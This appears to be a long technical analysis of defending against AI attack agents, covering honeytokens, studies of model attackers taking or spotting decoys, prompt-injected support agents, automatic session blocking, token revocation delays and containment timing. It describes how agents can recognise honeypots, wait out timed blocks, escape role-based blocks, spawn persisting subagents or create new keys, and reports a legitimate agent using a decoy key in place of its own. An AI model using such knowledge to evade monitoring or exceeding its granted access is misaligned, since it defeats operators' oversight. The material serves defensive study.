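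The first two rows of the table show that the models marked traps about as often as real weaknesses, so they may have been willing to mark almost anything rather than fooled by the traps. Marking a line in a questionnaire has no consequences, such as setting off an alarm. The blogger hrbrmstr points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (2026) that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. An agent in a real attack can investigate first, and it may have instructions to stay unnoticed.

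The results were more mixed in the live attacks that Roh and colleagues recorded. In every run, the instructions told the attacker to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but ARTEX still reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. On 20 of those, it had no working attack. Five of the 30 reports described another item as a decoy. In one of them, ARTEX concluded that a leaked administrator password was a decoy because the login failed, and then reported a fake key from the same file as real. Roh and colleagues cite the questionnaire's finding and consider this a similar pattern, although they didn't establish the order in which ARTEX found the items.

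Opus 4.8, however, never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs of the live test, although it chose to attack 73% of the traps in the questionnaire. The results can differ because the questionnaire measured which traps the model would touch, while the live test measured which secrets it ultimately believed were real.

A honeytoken alerts the defender when an agent tries to use it. An agent that doubts an AWS key can check it by using it, and AWS will log most such attempts whatever the agent concludes. A sceptical agent that verifies everything could therefore set off more alerts than a careless one. To avoid an alert, the agent has to reject the decoy on appearance alone, without testing it.

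Some agents can recognise whole decoy systems. *Say Shibboleth* cites a test of Rouxii, an attack agent that correctly identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt contained specific clues and 19% when it didn't. Anyone can study open-source honeypots in advance. A single decoy key with an ordinary name in an ordinary file offers far less to study, so the 97% probably overstates how well agents would recognise one.

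A warning can also change an agent's behaviour without any specific clues. Tracebit ran ten leading models as attackers in a live AWS environment containing decoys, and told some of the agents that deception might be present. According to hrbrmstr, the warning sharply reduced the attackers' success, and Claude Opus 4.7 was among the models with a large drop. An agent that distrusts every convenient key will presumably pass up some real ones too. This caution helps the defender because fewer attacks succeed, but it might also mean that agents touch fewer decoys and so raise fewer alerts.

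How much a decoy's realism matters is less clear. Weinberg compared 32 generic decoys with 32 of PHANTOM's company-specific ones and reports that "human acceptance" rose from 6.2% to 100%. Those figures also come from the scoring program, not from people. The three scanners that PHANTOM's decoys mostly evaded were simulated too.

PHANTOM writes 17 random characters after the "AKIA" that begins an AWS key, and the scoring program checks for 17, but real AWS keys have 16. This mismatch shows why a test against real software would have been worthwhile.

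Prinos and colleagues instead advise defenders to make bait obvious and plant it everywhere, because the models they studied took conspicuous passwords and keys 83% to 100% of the time. That advice is based on the questionnaire. Nobody seems to have compared how often the same attacking agents touch obvious and carefully disguised decoys in a live system. Until someone does, defenders can use both, since obvious decoys will catch the many agents that try everything and disguised ones have a better chance of catching the rest.

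The evidence supports relying on decoys to catch a good share of the agents that search for credentials, but a lack of alerts doesn't prove that no intruder is present. Defenders also shouldn't expect decoys to distract agents from a real weakness the way they distract people, since the models in the questionnaire attacked both the decoy and the real weakness.

### What decoys have caught outside the laboratory

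There is much more advice about decoys than evidence from real attacks by agents. Microsoft recommends deploying them against tools such as ARTEX, but doesn't report that a decoy has caught one. According to Tracebit (2026), OpenAI also recommends deception against attacking agents, Anthropic uses honeypots in its own security work, and Google DeepMind proposes them for detecting misaligned agents. These endorsements show that serious organisations think decoys are worth having, but they include no detection rates, and Tracebit has an obvious interest in collecting them.

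The clearest success in a real intrusion came around the turn of 2023, before attackers had agents like these, when decoy AWS keys revealed the breach of CircleCI. That case shows that the alerting works when someone tries a stolen key, and it should work equally well when an agent does.

Tracebit has worked out where its products would have raised alerts during the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026. The agents used credentials taken from a server to list AWS resources, and Tracebit sells decoy secrets of the kind they were looking for. They also tried to extract secrets from a build pipeline, where Tracebit's software can plant a different fake credential in every run. The reasoning is plausible, because agents that collect every secret they can reach will also collect the fake ones. But it is a supplier's reconstruction, and it assumes the decoys would have been in the right places.

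An extra alert might not have changed the outcome either. When OpenAI's agents read the company's cloud secrets on 19 July, responders had already received an alert but had not begun to stop the runs.

Tracebit's test in a live AWS environment comes closest to normal use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that, on average, the agents took a critical action within 14 minutes and the decoys gave about eight minutes' warning. The first alert therefore came roughly six minutes into a typical attack. Since eight minutes is an average, some runs gave less warning, and a team that takes ten minutes to react would usually be too late.

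### When an innocent agent takes the bait

The case for honeytokens rests on the idea that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch one. This is nearly true of people and ordinary programs. An employee knows which key to use, and a backup program does the same thing every night, so one exception to the alert rule covers it.

A language model reads whatever text it encounters and chooses what seems most useful for its task, and a well-made decoy looks useful. An honest agent also tends to try a stray key, as an attacking agent does, since both may run on the same model.

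Ghifiardi saw this happen in a later study, in which several attacking agents and one legitimate agent used the records service at the same time. The legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt but opened the debugging page anyway, used the fake key it found there instead of its own, and lost its access. Two further trials used a different model as the legitimate agent. In one, it saw the decoy and left it alone, and in the other it ran out of time. A conventional script in the legitimate role exported its records normally. These were single trials with small models, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

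Such an alert is only partly a false alarm. An agent that abandons its assigned key for one it happens to find would do the same with a real leaked key, and the agent's owner should want to know. But the alert doesn't mean an attacker is present, and a team that assumes so will waste time looking for one.

Diverting a visitor by mistake could also do damage, because Roh and colleagues' router never returns a diverted visitor to the real application. A customer's shopping agent, for example, would place its orders in the copy, and they would never reach the retailer. Roh and colleagues tested for this with a harmless program, which the router never diverted in 117 runs, but the program only followed links and didn't log in, search or buy anything.

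Even if an agent rarely touches a decoy during normal work, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 1,000 tickets a day, and an attack leads it to a decoy once every ten days. If the agent also touches a decoy on one in 1,000 normal tickets, the team gets ten false alarms for each real one. If the rate is one in 100,000, the team gets one false alarm for every ten real ones.

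Published tests are too small to distinguish these two cases. Rassul and Rashid had no false alarms in 485 harmless runs and calculate that the true rate is probably below 0.79%, which could still mean almost eight a day for this retailer. They ran 97 tasks five times each on one model, GPT-4o-mini. If each task counts only once, the same calculation gives a limit of 3.8%, or 38 a day. If the true rate were one in 1,000, 485 independent runs would still have a 62% chance of producing no false alarms.

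The choice of decoy affects this rate. Rassul and Rashid gave their fake tools openly malicious names so that an honest agent would have no reason to call them. But an honest agent that can't log in may try a stray password. The advice to plant obvious bait everywhere therefore works better for places the retailer's own agents never visit, such as an old server, than for the files and pages they read every day.

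The retailer can measure how often harmless runs touch a decoy during its trial run on past tickets. If 3,000 varied, harmless runs touch none, the retailer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. Some of those runs should include an expired token or a tool that returns an error, because an agent has the most reason to try another key when its proper access has failed. The retailer should repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

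## Turning an alert into loss of access

Suppose hidden text in a ticket leads the support agent to call the decoy tool for exporting all customers. The call returns an error and raises an alert, but the agent keeps its tokens and can try something else. In Tracebit's live test, decoys gave about eight minutes' warning on average, and waiting for an employee to read the alert could easily use up that time. Software therefore has to take the first steps, and the retailer has to decide beforehand what the software may do.

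### From the alert to a refused request

The software first confirms that the alert came from a real decoy. It then identifies the client that touched the decoy and sets an enforcement point to refuse that client's requests, which can stop the agent's next call. Next, it withdraws the client's tokens and stops its process, along with any subagents it started. Finally, someone has to look for keys, accounts or scheduled jobs that the agent created, because these may still work. According to Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend cutting off credentials, outgoing connections and tools all at once, while restricting data and increasing logging.

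The client should be one running session, not the support agent as a whole. The retailer starts a fresh agent for each ticket, so it can block the session for ticket 58213 while the others keep running. An alert from the decoy tool is easy to trace to a session because the gateway receives the session's token with the call. An attempt to use the decoy database login is harder to trace because the database log shows which server it came from, and that server may be handling fifty tickets. To identify the session, the retailer could give each one its own decoy login or record which session opened each connection.

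Ghifiardi timed the first part of this chain in a third study, on a small virtual machine in Google's cloud. The machine ran a gateway, a scripted attacker, a legitimate client and OpenCanary, an open-source honeypot. Ghifiardi gave the attacker a valid token so that only the alert could make the gateway refuse it. The attacker used the token to export records, then tried to log in to the honeypot.

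An adapter checked that the resulting alert came from the honeypot, removed the submitted password, signed the message and sent it to the gateway. The gateway blocked the attacker 13 milliseconds after the honeypot logged the attempt. The attacker's next export failed within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, an upper bound that includes the request time and the test's polling time. The legitimate client then completed all 100 of its requests.

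An earlier version of the gateway took at most 266 milliseconds. Both measurements are single observations on one machine without heavy load. They suggest that software that controls the enforcement point can go from an alert to a refusal in under a second, but they don't show the typical delay for a company with services in several regions.

Such a fast response would be dangerous if anyone could trigger it, so Ghifiardi's gateway accepted alerts only from a verified sensor. It refused an alert that the attacker had forged. It also rejected duplicate alerts, and it rejected any signed alert more than 30 seconds old so that an attacker couldn't record one and use it later. The gateway identified clients by their network connection and ignored a header in which a client can claim another address, so clients couldn't forge their identity. When the blocked attacker tried that header, the gateway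 still refused its request.

In a fourth study, which used real language-model agents, the gateway blocked three of them 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving them a fake key. It acted as soon as each agent first used the key, so nearly all of that time was the agent's delay between receiving the key and trying it. The gateway then refused 58 further requests from the three agents without affecting the other agents. None of the agents stole any records, but that can't be attributed entirely to the block, because all 90 of their export attempts went to an address that didn't exist.

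### Why a revoked token may still work

The gateway can block a session only if the session's requests pass through it. An outsider with a stolen token may go straight to the service, in which case the company has to revoke the token itself. In *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works*, Lane (2026) reports that Michał Piszczek divides revoking a token into recording the decision, distributing it, enforcing it and stopping work already under way. A company can record the decision but fail at the other three parts.

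The record service can verify the support ticket's token from its signature and contents alone, without contacting the issuer. The signature on this kind of token, known as self-contained, stays valid even after the issuer revokes the token. If the retailer revokes the token at 08:03, the record service will still accept it until it expires at 08:15, unless the service receives newer information.

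The service can check whether a token is still valid by asking the issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines this exchange, in which the service sends the token and the issuer returns "active: true" or "active: false". If the service caches the answer, a revoked token can keep working until the cached answer expires. Richer suggests turning caching off where the data is highly sensitive. The retailer's payment service could check with the issuer on every refund, while the record service caches results for 30 seconds.

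A service can also check a list of revoked tokens. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a common format for such lists and was awaiting final publication as an internet standard in November 2026. If each service downloads a new list every five minutes, a revoked token may work for up to five minutes more. If services have no list or other contact with the issuer, the only option, according to the OAuth guide *Revoking Access*, is to stop issuing new tokens and wait for the old ones to expire.

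In the third method, the issuer notifies services of a revocation as soon as it happens. Microsoft calls its version continuous access evaluation and made it generally available in January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). If an administrator disables a user, Microsoft's identity service sends an event to the email service, which rejects that user's tokens even though they haven't expired.

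Because events can end access early, Microsoft lets tokens in sessions that use continuous access evaluation last up to 28 hours instead of the usual one hour. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* says this doesn't weaken security. That holds only if someone or something notices the misuse. Otherwise, a thief may be able to use a copied token for up to 28 hours.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way to revoke a token. It lets a program revoke only its own tokens, so a monitoring tool can't use it to cut off a hijacked agent. The issuer also returns the same success code whether or not the token ever existed, so the code doesn't prove that any access has ended.

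Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, proposes a request that a security tool can send to revoke all of a user's tokens. A success response means only that revocation has begun, though the issuer may send a separate notice when it has finished. The support agent's tokens name customer 4821 as the user, so this request could log an innocent customer out everywhere to stop one agent. The retailer's own issuer should therefore accept orders to revoke by ticket number.

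### Delays at three cloud providers

Large cloud providers publish their own estimates of how long a change takes:

| Provider | Change | Documented delay |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Disabling a user or revoking their sessions | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes |
| Microsoft | Changing an access policy or a group's members | Up to a day, or two hours for some policy updates |
| Google Cloud | Changing an access policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer |
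| Google Cloud | Changing a group's members | Typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer |
| AWS | Changing the policy on temporary credentials | Possibly a few minutes |

Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* says that removing a member from a group generally takes longer to propagate than adding one. A defender who needs to cut off an agent quickly should therefore deny it access directly rather than remove it from a group.

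The events Microsoft lists concern users, but an agent often runs as a service principal. Collab365 Spaces' *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) describes a similar feature for some service principals, which can lose access within minutes instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes. The feature applies to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, so a company can't assume its other services will react as quickly.

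AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that AWS can't revoke temporary credentials but checks their permissions at every use, so the defender changes the permissions instead. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that denies everything to every current session of a role (a set of permissions that programs can take on). The denial also covers sessions that start within about 30 seconds after someone presses the button, because the change takes time to spread. A thief who can still take on the role after that gets a working session again. Every legitimate user of the role also has to start a new session and may lose unsaved work.

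To allow a narrower block, the retailer can put the ticket number in the "source identity" that AWS lets an issuer attach when a session begins. It can then deny all access to ticket 58213 without affecting the role's other sessions. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says that nobody can change this label afterwards and that it carries over when the session takes on another role. An ordinary session name can change when the session switches roles, so an agent could escape a block based on the name.

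Piszczek proposes multiplying the delay by the rate of accepted actions. Lane notes that at 100 actions a second, a 15-minute delay allows 90,000 actions. That rate fits a script better than a language model. An agent that makes one call per turn, with turns of 2 to 10 seconds, would make 90 to 450 calls in that time. Either is enough for a theft, since the attackers who exported Cloudflare's support cases needed less than four minutes.

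The credential broker avoids most of these delays for the retailer's own agents, because it can stop attaching tokens to the blocked session's requests. The published delays matter much more for stolen credentials and for any agent that connects to services directly.

### Subagents, unfinished work and new keys

Blocking a session doesn't necessarily stop the agents it started. If the support agent has asked a subagent to check a courier's records, the subagent may have its own token and be running on another machine. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that depend on a heartbeat, a regular proof from the parent agent that it is still running. Its subagents lose access soon after the proofs stop. Nobody has to find each subagent, but they can all keep working until their access ends.

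Stopping every subagent may also be wrong, because one subagent can serve several parents. If the courier subagent works for fifty tickets, the retailer should withdraw only the authority that came from ticket 58213. *VERA* (2026) proposes a way to revoke the authority from one parent and leave the rest in place. The retailer can avoid the problem by starting a separate subagent for each ticket, which is simpler if the subagents use few resources.

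Revocation can also miss work that a service has already accepted. If the agent queued a refund before it was blocked, the program that processes the queue will pay it without checking the agent's token again. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) argues that a revocation isn't complete until the system has dealt with such work, either by letting it finish, preventing it from taking effect or attaching it to authority that is still valid. For refunds, the payment service should check that the ticket is still in good standing just before it pays. A short delay before each payment would give the alert time to arrive.

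To find new credentials, the retailer should start with the logs and list everything the session created since its first misuse, including API keys, accounts, administrator roles and scheduled exports. Lane also mentions presigned URLs, web links that let anyone who has them open a file for a limited time. The label that AWS carries from one role to the next makes this search easier, because a later session has the same ticket number as the first. If the session had no permission to create keys or accounts, the search should be short, but someone should still do it in case the agent found a flaw.

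### How many alerts are hostile

How far the software should go on its own depends on what share of its alerts are hostile. The table works this out for ten days of the retailer's tickets, or 10,000 sessions, if one session is hostile and a hostile session touches a decoy 95% of the time:

| | 0.1% of benign sessions touch a decoy | 0.001% of benign sessions touch a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected alerts from the hostile session | 0.95 | 0.95 |
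| Expected alerts from the 9,999 benign sessions | 10.0 | 0.10 |
| Share of alerts that are hostile | About 9% | About 90% |

The 95% matters much less than the benign rate. If only half of hostile sessions touched a decoy, the shares would fall to about 5% and 83%, though the retailer would miss half of the attacks.

The retailer can't easily prove that it is in the better column, because that would take about 300,000 harmless runs without an alert. That is ten months of tickets, and a hundred times the size of its trial on past tickets. A legitimate agent in one of Ghifiardi's trials used a decoy in place of its own key, so the retailer should plan for the worse column with any decoy its own agents can reach.

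A second signal can help more than a better decoy. Suppose a session that touched the decoy also tries to email an unknown address. If 95% of hostile sessions and 0.1% of benign ones do this, the same rates as for touching the decoy, and the two signals are independent within each group, about 99% of sessions with both signals are hostile. The true share is probably lower, because a confused but benign agent may well do both for the same reason.

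### When to block, slow down or ask

A 9% chance of an attack might seem too low to justify blocking anyone. Whether it is depends on the costs. Blocking at once is worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × C

where p is the share of such alerts that are hostile, L is the damage that an immediate block prevents but a later human decision would not, and C is the cost of blocking an innocent session. At 9%, L must be more than about 10.5 times C. At 90%, it only has to be more than about a tenth of C.

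Suppose pausing one ticket for 15 minutes costs the retailer $5 and shutting down the whole support agent for a day costs $5,000. If an alert has a 9% chance of being real, pausing the ticket pays off when it would prevent more than about $53 of damage, and shutting down the agent pays off above about $52,600. At 90%, those thresholds fall to about 53 cents and $526. The retailer should therefore pause the ticket immediately even on a weak alert, but shut down the whole agent only on strong evidence of a large loss.

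This works because the pause is easy to undo. About ten of every eleven pauses will hit innocent sessions, but each one only slightly delays a reply to a customer. The 11 alerts arrive over ten days, so an employee can review each one. Ghifiardi also recommends reversible and narrow responses when the clients are AI agents, and used a block that ended after 15 minutes.

Some blocks persist after they are reversed. According to Microsoft, when an administrator disables a user and immediately re-enables them, the user typically waits 15 minutes to regain access to SharePoint and Teams and 35 to 40 minutes for Exchange. The software can lift a block at the retailer's own gateway immediately, so it should block the agent there first. It should also freeze the agent's process instead of deleting it, so that an innocent agent can resume its work and investigators can examine a hostile one.

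If a block ends automatically after 15 minutes, the hostile agent may wait and then continue. Ghifiardi's later gateway extends the block if a new alert arrives, but an agent that just waits won't trigger one. For a support ticket, the retailer could keep the session blocked until an employee has looked at it and have staff answer the customer in the meantime.

Slowing the agent down is useful when even a short block would be disruptive, such as when the agent is halfway through a night's accounting. An attack of 40 calls, one every six seconds, lasts four minutes. A limit of one call a minute stretches it to 40 minutes, which gives an employee time to decide whether to block the agent. The limit won't help if a single call does the damage, so the gateway should also hold emails, payments and deletions until someone approves them.

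A person should approve any step that is hard to reverse or affects many users, such as replacing a key that several services share. If the attack could do irreversible damage before anyone can respond, the software should apply the narrowest block that stops it and then refer the decision to a person. Help Net Security reports that Rittenhouse and Johnson likewise favour circuit breakers, which suspend an agent without human confirmation when it crosses a threshold.

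The people on call also need clear instructions, as OpenAI's delays in June and July showed. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security research firm IANS advises companies to define in advance which behaviour counts as an incident and how to isolate the agent.

For its four honeytokens, the retailer might choose these responses:

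| Honeytoken | What the alert identifies | Automatic response | Decision for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database login | A server, or one session if each has its own login | Block the session, or send new tickets to another server and hold the first one's emails and payments | Whether to rebuild the server and replace its secrets |
| AWS key | The build that leaked the key | Hold that build's release | Which real secrets to replace |
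| Customer record | The account that ran the query | Limit how many more records it can read | Whether the account's owner had a good reason |
| Export tool | One ticket's session | Block the session | Whether to release the session or close the ticket |

The customer record gets the mildest response because reports may also include it and curious employees may open it. An alert triggered by mail to the record's address doesn't identify any client, so the software has nothing to block.

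### When an attacker wants the alert

An automatic block gives attackers a new way to do damage. Someone who can't steal from the retailer may still be able to shut down its support agent by making the agent look hostile.

The most direct way for an attacker to cut off access is to forge an alert, which Ghifiardi's signatures and time limits address. But an attacker who takes over the monitoring tool can send properly signed alerts. Parecki warns that an order to log a user out everywhere creates a new way to deny service. The proposal recommends that the credential for sending such orders allow nothing else and cover only the users its holder is responsible for. The retailer can go further and let the monitoring tool block single sessions but not the whole agent.

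Blocking can also cut off innocent users who share an address with the attacker. If an office's computers all reach the internet through one address, and the gateway identifies clients by address, one person who touches a decoy cuts off everyone in the office. Ghifiardi lists this as a limit of the test system. Giving each session a signed token avoids the problem, provided the attacker can't copy another session's token. If an attacker does use a copied token, blocking it also stops the honest session, but that session needs a new token anyway because the old one was stolen.

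Of the ways an attacker can trigger a suspension on purpose, prompt injection is the hardest to prevent. An attacker can send ten tickets whose hidden text tells the agent to call the export tool. Better detection won't help, because each session did follow the attacker's instructions and each alert is correct. If a rule suspends the whole support agent after ten alerts in an hour, those tickets are enough to close the support desk. Blocking only the ten sessions would stop the attacker's tickets without affecting honest customers.

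The retailer still needs to respond to a sudden wave of alerts, because it may be a real attack on many accounts. It could keep blocking individual sessions, hold all large refunds and call an employee, while the agent continues to answer ordinary questions. An attacker could still delay those refunds, but that is much less disruptive than a full shutdown. Limiting the number of automatic blocks per hour would be a mistake, because an attacker could use up the limit with harmless decoy calls and then start the real theft.

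An attacker who finds the decoy AWS key can also publish it, and strangers and scanners will then try it. Each attempt raises an alert that names the build where the retailer planted the key, even though the people using it never had access to that build. The software should hold the build's release after the first alert and group later alerts from that key, so that they don't hide an alert from another decoy.

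## Setting credential lifetimes and testing whether the response is fast enough

Blocking a session protects the customer list only if the block takes effect before the list leaves the company. The retailer has already mapped what each credential can reach and used that to estimate how long a theft would take. It now needs to compare that estimate with its own response time, choose credential lifetimes that help prevent theft, and test whether the defences work as planned.

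### The condition for containment

When a honeytoken raises the alarm, the time to contain an agent is a sum:

time to contain = time until the agent touches a decoy + detection delay + response delay

The detection delay runs from the touch of a honeytoken to the alert, and the response delay runs from the alert to the first refused request. The defence prevents the harm if the two delays add up to less than the time to harm.

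The idea goes back to Schwartau's *Time-based security explained* (1998). Banks rate a vault by how long it withstands a cutting torch, and Schwartau applies the same measure to computer networks. A system is secure if P > D + R, where P is how long the protection holds, D is the time to detect an attack and R is the time to react. Detection can't begin until the agent finds the decoy, so it helps to count that wait separately.

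Suppose a theft takes five minutes, the agent touches a decoy after one minute, and every alert identifies the session to block. Software can block the session within a second, while an employee takes 15 minutes:

| Decoy and response | Until the touch | Detection delay | Response delay | Time to contain | Under 5 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database login, automatic block | 1 min | 1 s | 1 s | 1 min 2 s | Yes |
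| Database login, employee | 1 min | 1 s | 15 min | 16 min 1 s | No |
| AWS key with a quick log, automatic block | 1 min | 2 min | 1 s | 3 min 1 s | Yes |
| AWS key with a slow log, automatic block | 1 min | 30 min | 1 s | 31 min 1 s | No |

A response in less than about four minutes is fast enough for the database login, but even an instant response may be too late for the AWS key because the delay is in Amazon's logging.

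Many security teams have a target time for acknowledging alerts, but acknowledging an alert doesn't stop the activity that triggered it. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* describes a hypothetical team that meets its five-minute target and still loses the data before an analyst begins to investigate. The retailer should therefore measure the response delay up to the first refused request.

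How quickly people respond also depends on the time of day. Schwartau gives an example in which a team needs two minutes to notify someone, five for that person to reach a computer and two to fix the problem, but adds that notification alone can take up to 64 hours. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) describes the hijacking of an Ethiopian Airlines flight in February 2014 by its co-pilot, who told ground control about it himself. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 am without a Swiss escort because the Swiss air force didn't fly before 8 am on weekdays.

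A response that is faster than the attack on average can still often come too late. If time to contain averages four minutes, time to harm averages five, and the two are independent and exponentially distributed, the response comes first in only 56% of attacks. For it to come first in 95% of them, time to contain would have to average about 16 seconds.

Past breaches rarely met the condition. Farhang and Grossklags examined malware and hacking incidents up to 2016 in a public database. The 150 incidents with an exact discovery time took 198 days to discover on average. Only four incidents had exact times for both the discovery and the removal of data, and in all four the data was removed before the breach was discovered. Four cases are too few to give a rate, and having so few shows how seldom companies publish the times that a defender would need.

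If the retailer doesn't trust its estimate of the time to harm, it can follow Schwartau's advice and assume that its protection holds for no time. It then asks how much damage an intruder could do before the response. An agent that tries to delete a storage account every four seconds, roughly Storm-3168's rate, could make 240 attempts in 16 minutes.

### When a token expires before the damage is done

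A stolen token stops working when it expires, even if nobody notices the theft. Let L be the token's lifetime and H the time to harm. If a thief copies the token at a random moment of its lifetime and starts using it immediately, the remaining time is equally likely to be anything from zero to L. The token expires first if the remaining time is less than H, so:

chance that the token expires first = H / L, or 1 if L is at most H

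| Token lifetime | Harm takes 5 minutes | Harm takes 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 60 minutes | 8% | 2.5% |
| 15 minutes | 33% | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 100% | 30% |

Shortening a credential's lifetime helps most when the lifetime gets close to the time to harm. For a theft that takes five minutes, cutting the lifetime from a day to an hour adds about 8 percentage points of protection, while cutting it from 15 minutes to 5 adds 67. A secret that lasts for years will almost never expire in time. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, GitGuardian found that more than 64% of the leaked secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

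The formula is too optimistic when the thief gets the token early. In the parcel-ticket attack, the support agent reads the hidden text soon after it receives its token. If it then sends a 15-minute token to an outsider, the outsider has almost 15 minutes to use it, and the chance that it expires within five minutes is close to zero instead of 33%. If a thief copies tokens as soon as the issuer creates them, expiry protects against the theft only when the lifetime is no longer than the time to harm. The lifetime in the formula should also include any time that a service keeps accepting an expired token because it cached an earlier check.

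A stolen token works until it expires or someone revokes it. If the token lasts 15 minutes and the thief can't renew it, an employee who takes 16 minutes to respond can't shorten the thief's access. The employee still has to find out how the thief got the token, because the same method may work again.

The retailer should start by setting each token's lifetime according to how long its step takes. If the support agent normally reads a customer's record within two minutes, a five-minute token leaves room for a slow model and also meets the five-minute time to harm. This doesn't work for refunds, because an agent with a payment credential may need only seconds to issue a false refund, and a token that lasted a few seconds would fail whenever the model paused. The retailer should instead make each refund token valid for one payment on one order.

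*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* likewise lists limits on the number of uses alongside expiry, because a call that is valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. It also warns that people who get too many requests for fresh authorisation grow tired of them and grant broad "remember my approval" permissions. That problem arises only where a person approves each renewal. If software approves renewals, the main drawback is load on the issuer, which may handle up to 12 times as many requests when lifetimes fall from an hour to five minutes.

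### Why the formula fails for a hijacked agent

A hijacked support agent can keep getting new tokens, so H/L doesn't describe the attack's chance of success. If tokens last five minutes and renew automatically, a theft that takes ten minutes uses two or three tokens but is otherwise unaffected.

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), every permission has a finite lifetime. If an agent needs access for longer, a controller grants it again at intervals, and each grant appears in the audit log. These renewals give the controller regular opportunities to refuse access, but they don't detect the hijacking.

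A token's lifetime limits how long an agent can keep its access after an alert, provided the issuer receives the alert and the agent can't create other credentials. Suppose the retailer's issuer stops renewing a session's tokens as soon as the session touches a decoy, but the message that should revoke the current token gets lost. A five-minute token will still expire within five minutes of the alert, or after two and a half on average if the alert comes at a random point in its lifetime. A one-hour token could leave the agent with access for almost an hour.

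### Rotation against a thief who comes back

An outsider may also steal a new token after the old one expires. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this kind of contest as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a secret key. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, and neither sees when the other has moved. Each player's score is the share of time they are in control minus the average cost of their moves.

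In the simplest version, the defender replaces the key every d minutes and the attacker steals it again every a minutes, with both starting at random moments. If a is at least d, the attacker makes at most one theft between two replacements, and the chance of a theft in any such interval is d/a. The theft falls on average in the middle of the interval, so the attacker then holds the key for half of it. Multiplying the two gives:

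attacker's share of the time = (d / a) × (1 / 2) = d / (2a)

If the retailer replaces a key every 15 minutes and the attacker steals it once a day, the attacker has access for 15/(2 × 1,440), or about 0.5%, of the time. If the attacker steals the key more often than the retailer replaces it, the share becomes 1 − a/(2d), where a is the time between thefts and d is the time between replacements. With weekly replacement and daily theft, the attacker has access 93% of the time.

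An attacker who has access 0.5% of the time has it for an average of seven and a half minutes a day. Copying the whole customer list takes five minutes. By the expiry formula, a 15-minute key stolen at a random moment would give the attacker about a 67% chance of finishing the copy on the first day. If the moment of theft varied independently from day to day, the chance of success within a week would exceed 99.9%, even though the attacker would still have access only 0.5% of the time.

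The game measures something else because van Dijk and colleagues designed it mainly for attackers who want lasting control, which they distinguish from a one-time mission. It is a fairly good model of an intruder who reads new emails as they arrive. It is not a good model of the theft of a customer list, because the attacker gains almost nothing from keeping the key after copying the list.

Frequent rotation can also persuade an attacker to give up, if stealing the key costs more than it earns. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, describes a company with 10,000 keys, each worth $4 a year to a thief. Stealing them all costs $10,000 and brings in $40,000 a year, so the attacker needs three months of control to break even. If the company replaces every key slightly more often than every three months, a rational attacker stops. The calculation again assumes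 that the value arrives steadily. AI agents probably lower the attacker's cost, since nobody has to make each decision by hand. If the theft cost $1,000 instead, the company would have to replace the keys about every nine days.

Changing keys on a fixed schedule is risky because an attacker who learns the schedule can steal each new key right after the change. For this reason, Bowers and colleagues criticise the common rule of changing passwords every 90 days and recommend random intervals. Random intervals help with passwords and static API keys, but less with tokens that state their own expiry time, because a thief who can read one knows when to come back for the next. The retailer gains more by moving these tokens somewhere the thief can't reach.

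### How policy checks change the sum

A policy check refuses a forbidden action at the first attempt, even if nobody has noticed that the agent is hijacked. Eurasia Review gives the hypothetical example of a German manufacturer whose software vendor legitimately reads thousands of drawings overnight, then requests one that belongs to another customer. The number of requests reveals little, but the file service can refuse the last one because it is outside the vendor's assignment.

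*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an agent that writes software. By the time someone detects a problem and shuts the agent down, its code may already be in a product. If all code must be reviewed before it joins the main version, keeping bad code out no longer depends on how quickly people respond. If a problem is found after that review, the company has to trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean check and remove it from every build.

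*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) goes further and argues that detection and reversal can never be enough when harm is irreversible and larger than the organisation can accept. For such harm, it says, either the agent must never hold the permission or the action must go through a separate path with its own authorisation. This is clearly right when a single call does the damage, because the first alert may come after that call. But it seems too strong when the damage takes many calls, since a fast block can stop the agent partway.

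Detection systems also need time before they work well. Help Net Security reports that Rittenhouse and Johnson advise collecting at least 30 days of an agent's normal activity before tuning the rules that flag unusual behaviour. A policy that denies every tool call it doesn't explicitly allow, however, works from the first day.

Some actions have to remain available because the agent's work depends on them. The retailer can limit their rate, amount or permanence, which lengthens the time to harm:

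| Limit | Harm to prevent | Time to harm without it | Time to harm with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten customer records a minute for all sessions together | Leak of 500 records | About 90 seconds | 50 minutes |
| $10,000 in refunds in any 24 hours | $15,000 in false refunds | Minutes | At least 24 hours |
| Deleted files stay recoverable for seven days | Permanent loss of a file | Seconds | Seven days |

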